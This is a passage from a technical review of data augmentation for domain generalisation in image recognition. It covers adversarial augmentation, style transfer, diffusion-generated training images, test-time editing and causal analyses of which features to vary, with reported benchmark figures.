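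ME-ADA was more accurate than Volpi and colleagues' method on SVHN (42.0% versus 35.7%) and MNIST-M (64.0% versus 58.7%), but slightly less accurate on USPS (79.1% versus 80.4%). On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy was 71.0% with standard training, 75.1% with Volpi and colleagues' method, 76.5% with mixup and 80.5% with ME-ADA.

ME-ADA's gains on individual corruptions suggest how it works. It helped greatly with random noise and one kind of blur, but slightly reduced accuracy on fog, brightness and contrast. Zhao and colleagues found that its benefits were mainly in high frequencies, meaning fine detail. Gradient ascent on pixels plausibly produces fine-grained changes, so the method helps when test images resemble the altered copies it trains on. If the gains came from general regularisation, they would not obviously be larger for noise than for fog.

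### Physical limits on the changes

Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023), in *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, use physical knowledge to keep the labels right. They work with lidar, a sensor that records the surfaces around a car as points in three dimensions. Their method learns adversarial deformations of objects such as cars, under several restrictions:

- Each point moves by at most 30 centimetres.
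- It moves only along the line between it and the sensor, so the deformed object hides the same things behind it as before.
- Neighbouring points move together, which keeps surfaces smooth.
- All cars seen from a similar angle share the same few sets of deformations, so the search cannot tailor a deformation to one car.

They trained a car detector in this way on German street data and tested it on American data from a different sensor. Average precision, which is higher when the detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms, rose from 40.9% to 44.6% on the American data. On a simulated set of unusual cars with crash damage, it rose from 22.5% to 30.4%. Performance on the German data barely changed.

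Attacks that deformed each car individually fooled the original detector more often than the shared deformations did, but training on them slightly reduced precision on the American data. The harm was much greater when the task was to label every point. IoU for cars on the American data fell from 72.1% with standard training to 35.5% with one of the individual attacks, while the shared deformations raised it to 82.4%.

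Lehner and colleagues also varied how specific the deformations were. They divided the cars into 1, 12 or 360 groups by viewing angle and learned separate deformations for each group. Precision on the American data was 40.4% with one group, 44.6% with 12 and 40.3% with 360. With one group, the deformations had to suit every car, so they were small and generic, while with 360 they overfitted the training cars. To cover a new environment, the changes therefore have to be large enough to matter but still plausible.

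### Searching over transformations instead of pixels

More recent methods outperform pixel-level adversarial augmentation. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods trained on a single environment: MNIST for the digits, photographs for PACS, and real images for DomainNet, a benchmark with 345 classes in six styles. AdvST in the table uses adversarial search to set the parameters of ordinary transformations, such as rotation angle.

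| Method | Digits | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volpi and colleagues' method | 54.6% | 37.8% | 24.3% |
| ME-ADA | 59.3% | 39.6% | 24.7% |
| RandAugment | 66.4% | 44.6% | 26.3% |
| AdvST | 80.1% | 64.1% | 27.1% |
| BiSDG (Heidari and colleagues' method) | 82.7% | 65.3% | 28.3% |

RandAugment, which picks its transformations at random, beat both methods that search over pixels. What a method can change seems to matter more than whether its search is adversarial. Changing an image's colour or shape can move it far from the original while keeping its label, whereas small changes to many separate pixels rarely do.

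Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, write the newer objective in a form very close to Volpi and colleagues' original:

$$\min_\theta\max_\omega\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(\theta;\tau(x;\omega),y)-\lambda\,d_\theta(\tau(x;\omega),x)\big].$$

$\tau$ is a set of transformations with parameters $\omega$, $d_\theta$ is again a distance in feature space, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\gamma$. With each PACS style used in turn as the only training environment, average accuracy was 57.8% with ERM, 61.1% with Volpi and colleagues' method and 67.1% with AdvST. The new paper's method reached 69.5% by also adjusting the learning rate during training.

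BiSDG creates five artificial environments from fixed combinations of transformations, including colour shifts, distortions and texture changes. These widen coverage in directions chosen in advance. BiSDG also has an adversarial part, which acts as a regulariser by penalising the network if its predictions change sharply under small perturbations of the input. Removing this penalty lowered average accuracy on the digits from 82.7% to 79.2%.

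*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that adversarial augmentation cannot cover arbitrary styles far from the source domain, and uses adversarial prompts for an image generator instead.

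## New environments from style transfer and image generators

Style transfer can give a photograph the colours and brushwork of a painting, and an image generator can produce a cartoon or sketch of the same kind of object. Both can cover environments much further from the training data than pixel-level adversarial changes can, but they rely on images from outside the training set. Style transfer uses paintings, and the generator relies on the images it was itself trained on.

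### Style transfer and MixStyle

Style transfer keeps the content of one image and takes texture and colour from another. A common method is AdaIN, or adaptive instance normalisation. An encoder network first turns both images into features arranged in channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern, such as a patch of red, occurs at each position. AdaIN then gives each channel of the content image the mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of the same channel in the style image:

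$$c'=\sigma_s\,\frac{c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+\mu_s.$$

Suppose a channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in a street scene, and mean 10 and standard deviation 1 in a painting. A position with the value 6 is one standard deviation above the street scene's mean, so it becomes 11, one standard deviation above the painting's mean. Positions that stood out before still stand out. A decoder network then turns the result into an image with the road and cars in the same places, so even per-pixel labels usually stay correct.

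MixStyle, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, transfers style inside the classifier during training. It takes two training images, averages the channel means and standard deviations of their features with random weights, and applies the result to one of the images. It needs no paintings or decoder. But if the two images have means of 4 and 10 in a channel, the new mean is always between 4 and 10, so MixStyle interpolates between styles in the training data, as mixup does between images.

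*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* compares MixStyle with ERM when training on only one environment. MixStyle raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 52.5% on PACS, where the environments differ in artistic style. Accuracy stayed at 59.6% on VLCS, which combines four collections of ordinary photographs that differ mainly in background and viewpoint. The coverage account predicts this contrast, since new styles do not cover new viewpoints, but it does not explain why accuracy fell from 54.5% to 39.0% on Office-Home, whose environments also differ in style.

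### How many styles, and which ones

Researchers using style transfer had disagreed about how many style images to use and what kind. Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, tested these choices separately. They trained networks to label every pixel in street scenes from a video game, then tested them on three collections of real street photographs. The styles came from a set of more than 100,000 paintings. Most experiments used a small network and three runs per setting. The scores below are mIoU averaged over the three collections.

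Style transfer helped more when it used more styles. With 15 styles, as in one earlier study, it improved on ordinary training, but only about as much as random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue did. Making three versions of each image from the same 15 styles helped somewhat. Drawing from 10,000 styles helped more, even with only one version per image, and raised the score from 23.1% with ordinary training to 32.5%.

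An earlier study had suggested choosing paintings by the complexity of their texture. Eisenhardt and colleagues drew 10,000 paintings from each of a low, a medium and a high range of complexity, and the scores were 32.1%, 32.2% and 32.2%. They think complexity matters only when the pool is small, because the effects of single paintings average out in a large one, but they did not test this by repeating the comparison with a small pool.

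**Paintings or matching styles.** They also took styles from the video game and from the real street photographs used for testing. Styles from paintings did better than every version that used styles from the test photographs. Styles from the game came fairly close, but their results varied more between runs.

The result fits learned invariance better than the idea that style transfer helps by covering the look of the test environments, since styles from those environments should then have worked best. When a road can have the texture of any painting, texture is no longer a useful clue, and the network has to rely on shape and layout. Street photographs also resemble one another, so they offer less variety than the same number of paintings. AdaIN copies only means and standard deviations, which may not capture what distinguishes a real street from a simulated one.

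Eisenhardt and colleagues combined their findings in a recipe called StyleMixDG. It uses 10,000 styles, several stylised versions of each image and random colour changes. It draws 80% of training images from the stylised set and 20% from the originals. The recipe raised the small network's score from 32.5% to 34.4%, so the large pool of styles accounts for most of the gain over ordinary training.

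Simple colour changes can come close to the full StyleMixDG recipe, depending on the network. With a ResNet-50 and a different output stage, the score was 31.5% with ordinary training, 37.9% with colour changes and 40.7% with StyleMixDG. With a vision transformer of similar size, the scores were 35.1%, 36.5% and 40.0%. Eisenhardt and colleagues suggest that transformers already rely less on texture.

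Style transfer can also remove information that a label depends on. In one study's ResNet-50 results, the IoU for roads rose from 44.6% to 80.2%, but for trains it fell from 3.5% to 2.8%. The researchers warn that stylising can blur small objects and make classes that differ mainly in texture impossible to tell apart.

### From a text prompt to a training example

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Its developers add noise to real images and train a network to predict the noise that they added. After $t$ steps, an image $x_0$ has become

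$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.04$, for example, the original has a weight of 0.2 and the noise a weight of 0.98. Starting from pure noise, the trained network can produce a new image by removing a little noise at a time, and a text prompt can steer each step.

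Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, re-implemented the main augmentation methods of this kind in one code base. The basic procedure is:

1. Take a labelled training image, such as a photograph of a dog.
2. Add noise for a fraction $s$ of the full number of steps. This fraction is the strength.
3. Write a prompt that names an environment and the class, such as "a clipart image of a dog".
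4. Let the diffusion model remove the noise under the guidance of the prompt.
5. Add the result to the training set with the original label, "dog".

The new image closely resembles the original at a low strength $s$ but comes mostly from the generator at a high one. High strengths worked better when Li and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs of common objects. On a reduced version of CIFAR-100, accuracy with the simplest method rose from 58.1% at $s=0.1$ to 66.2% at $s=0.9$.

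The inherited label is correct only if the generator can draw the class. The label is therefore less certain than after a flip or a change of brightness, and it can't be relied on for classes that differ in small details. On 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, accuracy was 41.9% with the original images alone and between 32.9% and 39.0% with generated ones. With 25 images of each type of blood cell, one method at strength 0.7 lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 70.4%, even though Li and colleagues had first adapted the generator to such images. The simplest method, at strength 0.3 and without adaptation, raised accuracy to 86.7%. Blood cells differ in features such as the shape of the nucleus, which a generator can easily change while the picture still looks plausible.

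### Gains on DomainNet

To test classifiers in new environments, Li and colleagues trained them on 20 real images for each of the 345 classes in DomainNet, or 6,900 in all. They generated five images from each original and tested the classifiers on all six environments. The table includes three of their five methods. Real Guidance is the basic procedure above. DiffuseMix joins part of the original image to part of a restyled version. Diff-Mix adapts the generator to the training images, then draws an object of one class into an image from another class, which places objects against unusual backgrounds.

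| Test environment | Originals only | DiffuseMix | Real Guidance | Diff-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (used for training) | 24.5% | 32.4% | 42.1% | 49.7% |
| Clipart | 6.4% | 10.5% | 22.4% | 31.6% |
| Paintings | 6.0% | 10.7% | 17.0% | 24.7% |
| Sketches | 2.3% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 24.9% |
| Infographics | 1.6% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| Quick drawings | 0.8% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Diff-Mix gained 25 percentage points on clipart, 23 on sketches and 19 on paintings, but only 4 on quick drawings (simple line drawings). Li and colleagues suggest that the generator is better at producing clipart, sketches and paintings, and that quick drawings are too unlike anything it can produce. This fits the coverage account, because the gains are largest where the generated images can resemble the test images.

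However, Diff-Mix also gained 25 points on real images, which the original training images already covered. With only 20 originals per class, much of the benefit may come from having more examples, which would improve the classifier in every environment. A useful comparison would be the same number of images generated from prompts that ask only for real photographs, but the DomainNet experiment does not include one.

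The prompts also name environments. The classifier trains on no clipart from DomainNet, but whoever writes the prompts has to know to ask for clipart. For the tumour classifier, someone would have to describe the next hospital's stain in words before seeing any of its slides.

### PAPT: learning styles that have no name

PAPT, or progressive adversarial prompt tuning, is the method that *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* introduces to avoid naming every environment. An image generator turns each word of a prompt into a vector. PAPT adjusts such vectors directly, including to values that correspond to no word:

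1. For each class, learn a vector that lets the generator reproduce the training images of that class.
2. Start a list of styles with a few ordinary descriptions, such as watercolour, oil painting and pixelated.
3. Learn a new style vector whose images still match their class but differ from the styles on the list.
4. Add the new vector to the list and search again. The experiments use a list of five.
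5. Train the classifier on the original images and on images generated in the different styles.

The search in the third step minimises

$$-\log p^{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_i\log p_i^{\text{style}},$$

where $p^{\text{class}}$ is the probability that the image belongs to the intended class, $p_i^{\text{style}}$ is the probability that it has style $i$ on the list, and $\lambda$ is 10. "Adversarial" here means that each new style competes with the earlier ones. The search does not look for images that the classifier gets wrong.

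As printed, the second term does not reward a new style. The style probabilities cover only the styles on the list and sum to one. With three styles, an image equally unlike all of them gets a probability of 1/3 for each, and the sum of the logarithms is $-3.3$. An image that is clearly a watercolour, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, has a sum of $-9.2$, so minimising the loss favours the watercolour.

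The learned styles still improved the results. Each column in the table is the one PACS environment used for training, and accuracy is averaged over the other three.

| Training data | Photographs | Art paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 34.0% | 58.6% | 66.4% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| With images from the prompt "a photo of a [class]" | 40.2% | 59.2% | 68.8% | 66.9% | 58.8% |
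| With learned class vectors and named styles | 55.6% | 68.9% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 66.3% |
| With one learned style as well | 58.7% | 69.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 70.2% |
| With all learned styles (PAPT) | 62.1% | 69.8% | 78.6% | 80.3% | 72.7% |

The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 71.1%. PAPT scored much higher than that method when trained on sketches (80.3% against 62.9%) but much lower when trained on art paintings (69.8% against 78.8%). The choice of starting styles made little difference, as PAPT averaged 72.1% and 72.6% with two other sets of three. On VLCS, PAPT reached 73.4%, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier method, so generated images can help with backgrounds and viewpoints as well as styles.

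### PAPT++: searching for images the classifier gets wrong

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAPT++*, add feedback from the classifier. Instead of learning prompts, they adjust a small set of additional weights in the generator. They first train these weights to produce images that match the class name but differ from one another, and store 32 reference images per class. They also train a classifier on the source environment. Then they repeat two steps eight times:

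- Adjust the generator to minimise $L_{\text{den}}-0.002\,L_{\text{risk}}$. $L_{\text{risk}}$ is the classifier's loss on newly generated images, so the generator moves towards images that the classifier gets wrong. $L_{\text{den}}$ is the generator's error when it removes noise from the reference images, which keeps it from forgetting what the class looks like.
- Generate 16 images per class, and train the classifier on these and the originals.

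The method's structure resembles Volpi and colleagues' algorithm, but it searches over the generator's weights instead of pixels. The noise-removal term serves the same purpose as their distance penalty.

PAPT++ improved on PAPT from 72.7% to 73.4% on PACS, from 73.4% to 74.2% on VLCS and from 62.0% to 65.4% on Office-Home. Xu and colleagues removed each term of the objective in turn. They checked the generated images on PACS with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and with a second classifier that was not used in the search.

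| Version | Images that CLIP assigns to the intended class | Second classifier's loss | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without $L_{\text{risk}}$ | 93.1% | 6.05 | 72.7% |
| Without $L_{\text{den}}$ | 61.8% | 7.30 | 70.7% |
| PAPT++ | 87.5% | 6.70 | 73.4% |

Most of the generated images show the right class when the search uses reference images, but without them it finds harder images, many of which no longer do. The search for hard images adds only 0.8 points on PACS and 2.0 on VLCS. The whole method gains 26.8 points over ordinary training on PACS, so most of the improvement comes from using a generator.

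Xu and colleagues also give a bound that makes the role of coverage explicit. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of class $k$ in the new environment, $\mathcal B_k$ the distributions of class-$k$ images that the generator can produce while it stays close to the references, and $L_{\max}$ the largest possible loss. Then

$$R_{\text{test}}\le\sum_k\pi_k\sup_{P\in\mathcal B_k}R_k(P)+L_{\max}\sum_k\pi_k\rho_k.$$

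$R_k(P)$ is the classifier's risk on distribution $P$, and $\rho_k$ is the total variation distance from the real class-$k$ images to the nearest distribution in $\mathcal B_k$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. If the generator can never produce 30% of the new environment's images in each class, the second term is at least $0.3\,L_{\max}$, however well the classifier does on generated images. The earlier bound for partly covered environments had a similar term, $uM$. Calculating $\rho_k$ requires images from the new environment, and its value depends largely on what the generator learned before the search began.

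### What the generator learned from

The classifiers in these experiments were not trained on the sketches in PACS and DomainNet, but the generator probably was trained on sketches. All three papers use versions of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, almost certainly including many sketches, cartoons and paintings. Generated sketches do extend the support of the classifier's training data, so the coverage account may describe the mechanism correctly. But the added coverage comes from the generator's training data, so sketches are no longer an environment that is absent from all the training data.

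The PAPT ablation shows that an image generator can directly supply an environment missing from the training data. When the classifier was trained on sketches and tested on three other environments, including photographs, adding images generated from the prompt "a photo of a [class]" raised accuracy from 27.5% to 66.9%. This was three quarters of PAPT's total gain with sketches as the training environment. The same prompt added only 6.2 points when the training environment was already photographs. However, it added just 0.6 points when the classifier was trained on art paintings, even though photographs were again missing. That classifier may already have done well on photographs, especially as it started from weights learned on ImageNet.

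These papers treat the generator's earlier training as an advantage. Li and colleagues credit its prior knowledge of clipart, paintings and sketches for their gains, yet describe the test environments as completely unseen. Xu and colleagues keep test images out of training and model selection, but this rule doesn't cover the generator's earlier training. None of the three papers reports an experiment that controls for the generator's training data, such as training a generator without any sketches and testing whether it still helps with sketches. The weak result on quick drawings is consistent with the gains depending on that data, but quick drawings may be hard for other reasons too.

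The same issue affects comparisons between methods. Mixup and pixel-level adversarial augmentation have only a few thousand training images to work with, whereas PAPT also draws on the generator's millions. When PAPT beats them, the extra data may matter more than the way the method searches. (Classifiers with pretrained weights raise a related question about coverage.)

No prompt in PAPT++ names a corruption, so corrupted images may be a better test of it. Models trained on clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 68.9% accuracy on the corrupted versions with ERM, 74.1% with PAPT and 82.3% with PAPT++. But the ERM baseline was weak. At the mildest level of corruption it scored 75.9%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary training in Qiao and colleagues' experiment, which used a different network. Their method, M-ADA, scored 90.5% at that level without an image generator, and PAPT++ scored 90.4%. At the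 most severe level, PAPT++ scored 69.5% and M-ADA 65.6%.

This objection applies less to style transfer. The paintings in StyleMixDG are also outside data, but they do not show the test environments, and they were more useful than styles from those environments.

### Generated images in distant environments

If gains depend on what a generator can draw, they should disappear in environments far from its training data. Zhuang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Lunch Augmentation by Revisiting Diffusion-Based Data Generation*, studied this with datasets that include satellite images, underwater scenes and defects on steel surfaces. Their task differs from domain generalisation because the detector gets one, five or ten labelled examples per class from the new environment, and they ask whether a generator can make useful additional examples from these.

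Zhuang and colleagues compared the features of original and altered images using a similarity measure called CKA. Flipped images were about as similar to their originals in distant environments as in familiar ones, but images from three diffusion models were much less similar in distant environments. They suggest that a diffusion model cannot separate noise from useful detail in an unfamiliar kind of image, so it fills in the picture from its own training data.

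Augmentation is supposed to change images, so low similarity alone would not prove that the generated ones are bad. Flipped images stayed similar to the originals but did not help. With one example per class, average precision over six collections was 13.9% with and without them. The detection results are stronger evidence against the generated images. Another detector achieved 24.0% precision with the original images alone. Precision was only 7.4% when Zhuang and colleagues applied Stable Diffusion directly, apparently with that same detector. With a newer generator, it was 11.2%.

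To address this, they add weaker noise, redraw mainly the background while keeping the labelled object, and discard images in which a detector no longer finds the object in the right place. With the same version of Stable Diffusion, this raised precision to 34.3%. Backgrounds are easier to generate because a green surface behind an unfamiliar object may still resemble the grass in ordinary photographs. But the method needs real examples from the new environment, which domain generalisation does not allow.

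### Changing the test image instead

In *Test-Time Modification*, Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano (2025) argue against generating new environments in advance, because the number of possible environments may be unlimited and a text prompt may not capture what an environment looks like. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of light and ten types of road already make 200 combinations. The training environment, by contrast, is known and needs only one description.

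They therefore leave the training data alone and edit each test image. If $f$ is the trained network, $G$ an image-editing model and $t^S$ a description of the training environment, the prediction for a test image $x$ is

$$f\big(G(x,t^S)\big).$$

Jadon and colleagues prompt an image editor to show street scenes on a bright, dry day, with every object in its original place. This brings the input within the range of the training data instead of widening that range to include the input. Because the editor may add or remove objects, they average the predictions for the edited and original images when the task is to label every pixel.

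With one editing model, the average mIoU of five networks trained on clear-weather street scenes rose from 50.4% to 61.4% in bad weather and from 28.6% to 46.3% at night. On a more varied set of American street scenes, the same editor made almost no difference (51.8% and 51.7%), while another raised the score to 54.2%. On drawings and other renderings of ImageNet classes, the method raised accuracy from 36.1% to 60.8%.

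The argument about numbers is strongest against methods that name each environment in a prompt. StyleMixDG does not list the test environments, and its random paintings still helped on real streets. Test-time editing does use some knowledge of the new environments, because the instructions behind the prompt mention expected problems such as weather and lighting. It also depends on a pretrained model, as generated training images do, because the editor has to recognise a dark shape at night as a car before it can redraw it in daylight.

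## Which features to vary and which to keep

Training on a wider range of inputs can make a classifier less accurate in new environments. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, trained networks on three of the four image styles in the PACS dataset and tested them on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.1% with ordinary training. Random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue raised it to 74.9%, but combining these four changes with six others, including rotations and flips, lowered it to 58.8%. The ten changes produce a wider range of images than the four do, so it matters which features augmentation varies as well as how far it extends the training data.

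### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Ilse and colleagues explain such results with a causal model. Suppose that some photographs come from Switzerland and others from a desert country. The country affects both the landscape and the animals, so most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. In the model, a hidden cause $c$ (the country) influences both the environment $d$ (the landscape) and the label $y$ (the animal). The environment produces some features of the image, $h_d$, such as the colours of the landscape. The label produces others, $h_y$, such as the animal's shape. The image combines the two:

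$$x=f_X(h_d,h_y).$$

A network trained on these photographs may rely on $h_d$, because sand predicts camels. One remedy would be to intervene in the world, for example by spreading sand on a Swiss pasture before photographing the cows. Augmentation can imitate this afterwards if it satisfies

$$\text{aug}\big(f_X(h_d,h_y)\big)=f_X\big(\text{do}(h_d),h_y\big),$$

where $\text{do}(h_d)$ means replacing the environment's features with random values. In words, altering the finished photograph must give the same image as altering the landscape first. Ilse and colleagues call this property intervention-augmentation equivariance. A random change of hue satisfies it only approximately, since it recolours the cow along with the grass.

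This condition is stricter than preserving the label. Horses and people are usually upright, and a network can use their orientation to recognise them. Rotating a photograph removes this clue without changing the label. Ilse and colleagues found that rotations alone drastically reduced accuracy on PACS.

### Choosing transformations with an environment classifier

To choose transformations automatically, Ilse and colleagues test how well each one hides the environment. For each of the ten transformations, they train a network to predict the environment from images altered by it, and measure the network's accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. They keep the transformation with the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs, and any others whose accuracy is within its standard error.

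| Data set | Chosen transformations | Accuracy with ERM | With the chosen transformations | With all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | Rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | Hue, shifts | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The rotated digits fit the coverage account well. Ilse and colleagues used angles of 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees and left out each in turn. Random rotations added 20.7 and 16.3 percentage points at 0 and 90 degrees, which lie outside the range of the other three angles, but only 2.5 and 1.2 points at 30 and 60.

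Changing the hue of the coloured digits helps because colour then no longer predicts the label, not because it widens the training data to cover the test digits. The task is again to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Both colours occur with both labels in training, so the test digits are already within the training support, and the colours added by changing the hue never appear in the test.

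The selection method could choose a transformation that turns every image black, since that would hide the environment perfectly. Someone therefore still has to supply a list of transformations that leave the label's features mostly intact. These transformations can alter some of the label's features and still help. In a linear simulation with five features from the environment and five from the label, Ilse and colleagues added strong noise to various subsets. Noise on all five environment features gave the same error as a regression that used only the label's features. Noise on some of the label's features increased the error, but it stayed below that of ordinary training as long as at least three environment features also received noise.

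### Hidden causes that affect both input and label

Sometimes the hidden cause also affects the label in ways the inputs do not fully reveal. Soil quality, for example, can affect both how much fertiliser a farmer uses and the crop yield. Ordinary regression then gives a biased estimate of the inputs' effect on the label, however much data it has. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) examines when augmentation reduces this bias.

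Akbar and colleagues assume that the causal function $f$ is invariant to the augmentation, meaning $f(gx)=f(x)$ for every alteration $g$. The altered data then have the same distribution as if someone had altered $X$ while the data were being generated. They call this a soft intervention, because it changes how $X$ arises without removing the hidden cause's influence on it.

Their linear example, slightly simplified, is

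$$X=T^\top C+N_X,\qquad Y=f^\top X+\kappa\,\epsilon^\top C+N_Y,\qquad X'=X+\gamma\,\Gamma^\top G.$$

$C$ is the hidden cause, $\kappa$ sets the strength of the confounding, and $G$ is random noise that the augmentation adds with strength $\gamma$. The matrix $\Gamma$ restricts the noise to directions in which $f$ is flat, so the original $Y$ remains correct.

Suppose $C$ measures how poor a field's soil is, and poor soil is also pale. Let the dose of fertiliser be $C+N_1$, the paleness $C+N_2$, and the yield the dose minus $C$, where $C$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent with variance 1. The true weights are 1 for dose and 0 for paleness. Since paleness does not affect the yield, we can add noise to it. The last column of the table shows the causal excess risk, which is the average squared difference between the model and $f$ when the inputs keep their usual distribution but no longer depend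 on the soil.

| Variance of the noise added to paleness | Weight on dose | Weight on paleness | Causal excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.56 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Akbar and colleagues prove that augmentation never increases this risk in their linear example. It reduces the risk only if it varies spurious features, like paleness here. The weight on paleness improves, but the weight on dose moves further from 1, because dose is now the only sign of poor soil.

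The benefit also depends on what changes in the new environment. If a lottery sets the doses but poor soil is still pale, paleness remains useful evidence about the soil. Augmenting with very large noise then raises the mean squared error from 0.78 to 1.5.

### The worst-case version

Akbar and colleagues also use the noise $G$ like an instrument, which NILE required to affect the yield only through the dose. Instrumental-variable regression minimises

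$$R_{\text{IV}}(h)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(Y-\mathbb E[h(X')\mid G]\big)^2\Big].$$

Unlike a true instrument, $G$ has no effect on the yield at all. In the field example, minimising $R_{\text{IV}}$ therefore sets the weight on paleness to zero but leaves the weight on dose undetermined. To fix this, Akbar and colleagues add the ordinary loss on the augmented data and minimise $R_{\text{IV}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{ERM}}(h)$.

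They prove that the result minimises the worst-case loss over a set of shifts that grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. The limit on the squared size of the shifts is $1+1/\alpha$ times the variance of the original noise, or 11 times for $\alpha=0.1$. In the field example, noise with variance 1 then has the effect of noise with variance 11, and the causal excess risk falls from 0.56 to 0.502. It can't fall below 0.5, because the method only strengthens the effect of the noise in the same direction.

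Simulations with 32 inputs agreed with the theory. Plain augmentation brought the estimates closer to the truth, the worst-case version brought them closer still, and instrumental regression alone was unstable. Akbar and colleagues kept the size of the data set fixed, so the gains did not come from having more examples. But the augmentation varied all 31 directions in which the function is flat, and these directions determine the function up to a constant factor. Another simulation used only about two thirds of them and gave similar results.

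They also tested the method on real data from an optical device. A screen shows an image of nine pixels, a webcam records it, and a sensor measures the light. Two hidden lamps disturb the recording and the measurement together. The table gives the normalised error, where 0 is perfect, averaged over 12 data sets. For the worst-case version, it shows the result for the best of three ways of choosing $\alpha$.

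| Augmentation | ERM | Plain augmentation | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| All of these | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Plain augmentation clearly helped. The worst-case version was noticeably better only with random noise, and that difference was smaller than the standard errors of 0.08 to 0.09. A score of 0.5 corresponds to the error of a model that predicts the same voltage for every image, so even the best augmentations left much of the bias.

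### Four kinds of feature and three kinds of augmentation

The paleness of the soil varies between fields and does not cause the yield, but it can still be worth using. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, build their theory around such features. They classify features by whether they vary between environments and whether they predict the label in general. For wildlife cameras, where each camera is an environment and the label is the species, examples would be:

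| Kind of feature | Varies between environments | Predicts the label in general | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No | Yes | The animal's markings |
| Noise | No | No | The direction the animal faces |
| Robust, environment-dependent | Yes | Yes | The habitat |
| Spurious, environment-dependent | Yes | No | The number of trees in view |

Habitat helps to identify animals because many photographs are blurred or show only part of the animal. A large grey shape may be an elephant if the photograph was taken in a Kenyan savanna, but not if it was taken in a Guatemalan forest.

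Across all possible cameras, the number of trees in view doesn't predict which animal is in a photograph, but it does when the photographs come from only a few cameras. If the only savanna camera has two trees in view, two trees become a sign of elephants. Photographs from more cameras would break this link, but even a million more from the same cameras would not.

Gao and colleagues distinguish augmentations by what they randomise. Generic augmentation, such as flipping, varies only noise features. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that depends on the environment, including habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises spurious features and keeps habitat.

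### The linear model and its four theorems

To compare these strategies, Gao and colleagues give each environment $d$ a list of attributes $\mu^{(d)}$, some robust and some spurious, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$. Each example's features are these attributes plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The label is a weighted sum of the example's object features and its environment's robust attributes, plus noise, where $\beta_{\text{robust}}$ is the vector of weights on the robust attributes.

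There are $D$ training environments, $p_{\text{robust}}$ robust attributes and $p_{\text{dom}}$ attributes in total. The ratio $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$ is large when environments differ much more than examples within one environment do. The theorems assume unlimited examples from each training environment, so any remaining error comes from having too few environments. The theorems concern the expected excess risk, which is how much the risk in new environments exceeds that of the best linear model.

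**Theorem 1.** Without augmentation, and with $D<p_{\text{dom}}$, the excess risk is at least

$$\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right).$$

The proof starts from the weights that least squares assigns to the environment-dependent features. These are $(\sigma^2I+M)^{-1}M\beta$, where $\beta$ is $\beta_{\text{robust}}$ with zeros added for the spurious attributes and $M=\frac1D\sum_d\mu^{(d)}\mu^{(d)\top}$. With $D$ environments, $M$ has rank at most $D$, and the learned weights are zero in every direction orthogonal to its range. Since the environments are random, these directions contain a share $1-D/p_{\text{dom}}$ of $\beta$'s squared length on average. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound because it does not change the environment-dependent features.

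**Theorem 2.** With targeted augmentation, and with enough environments, the excess risk is at most

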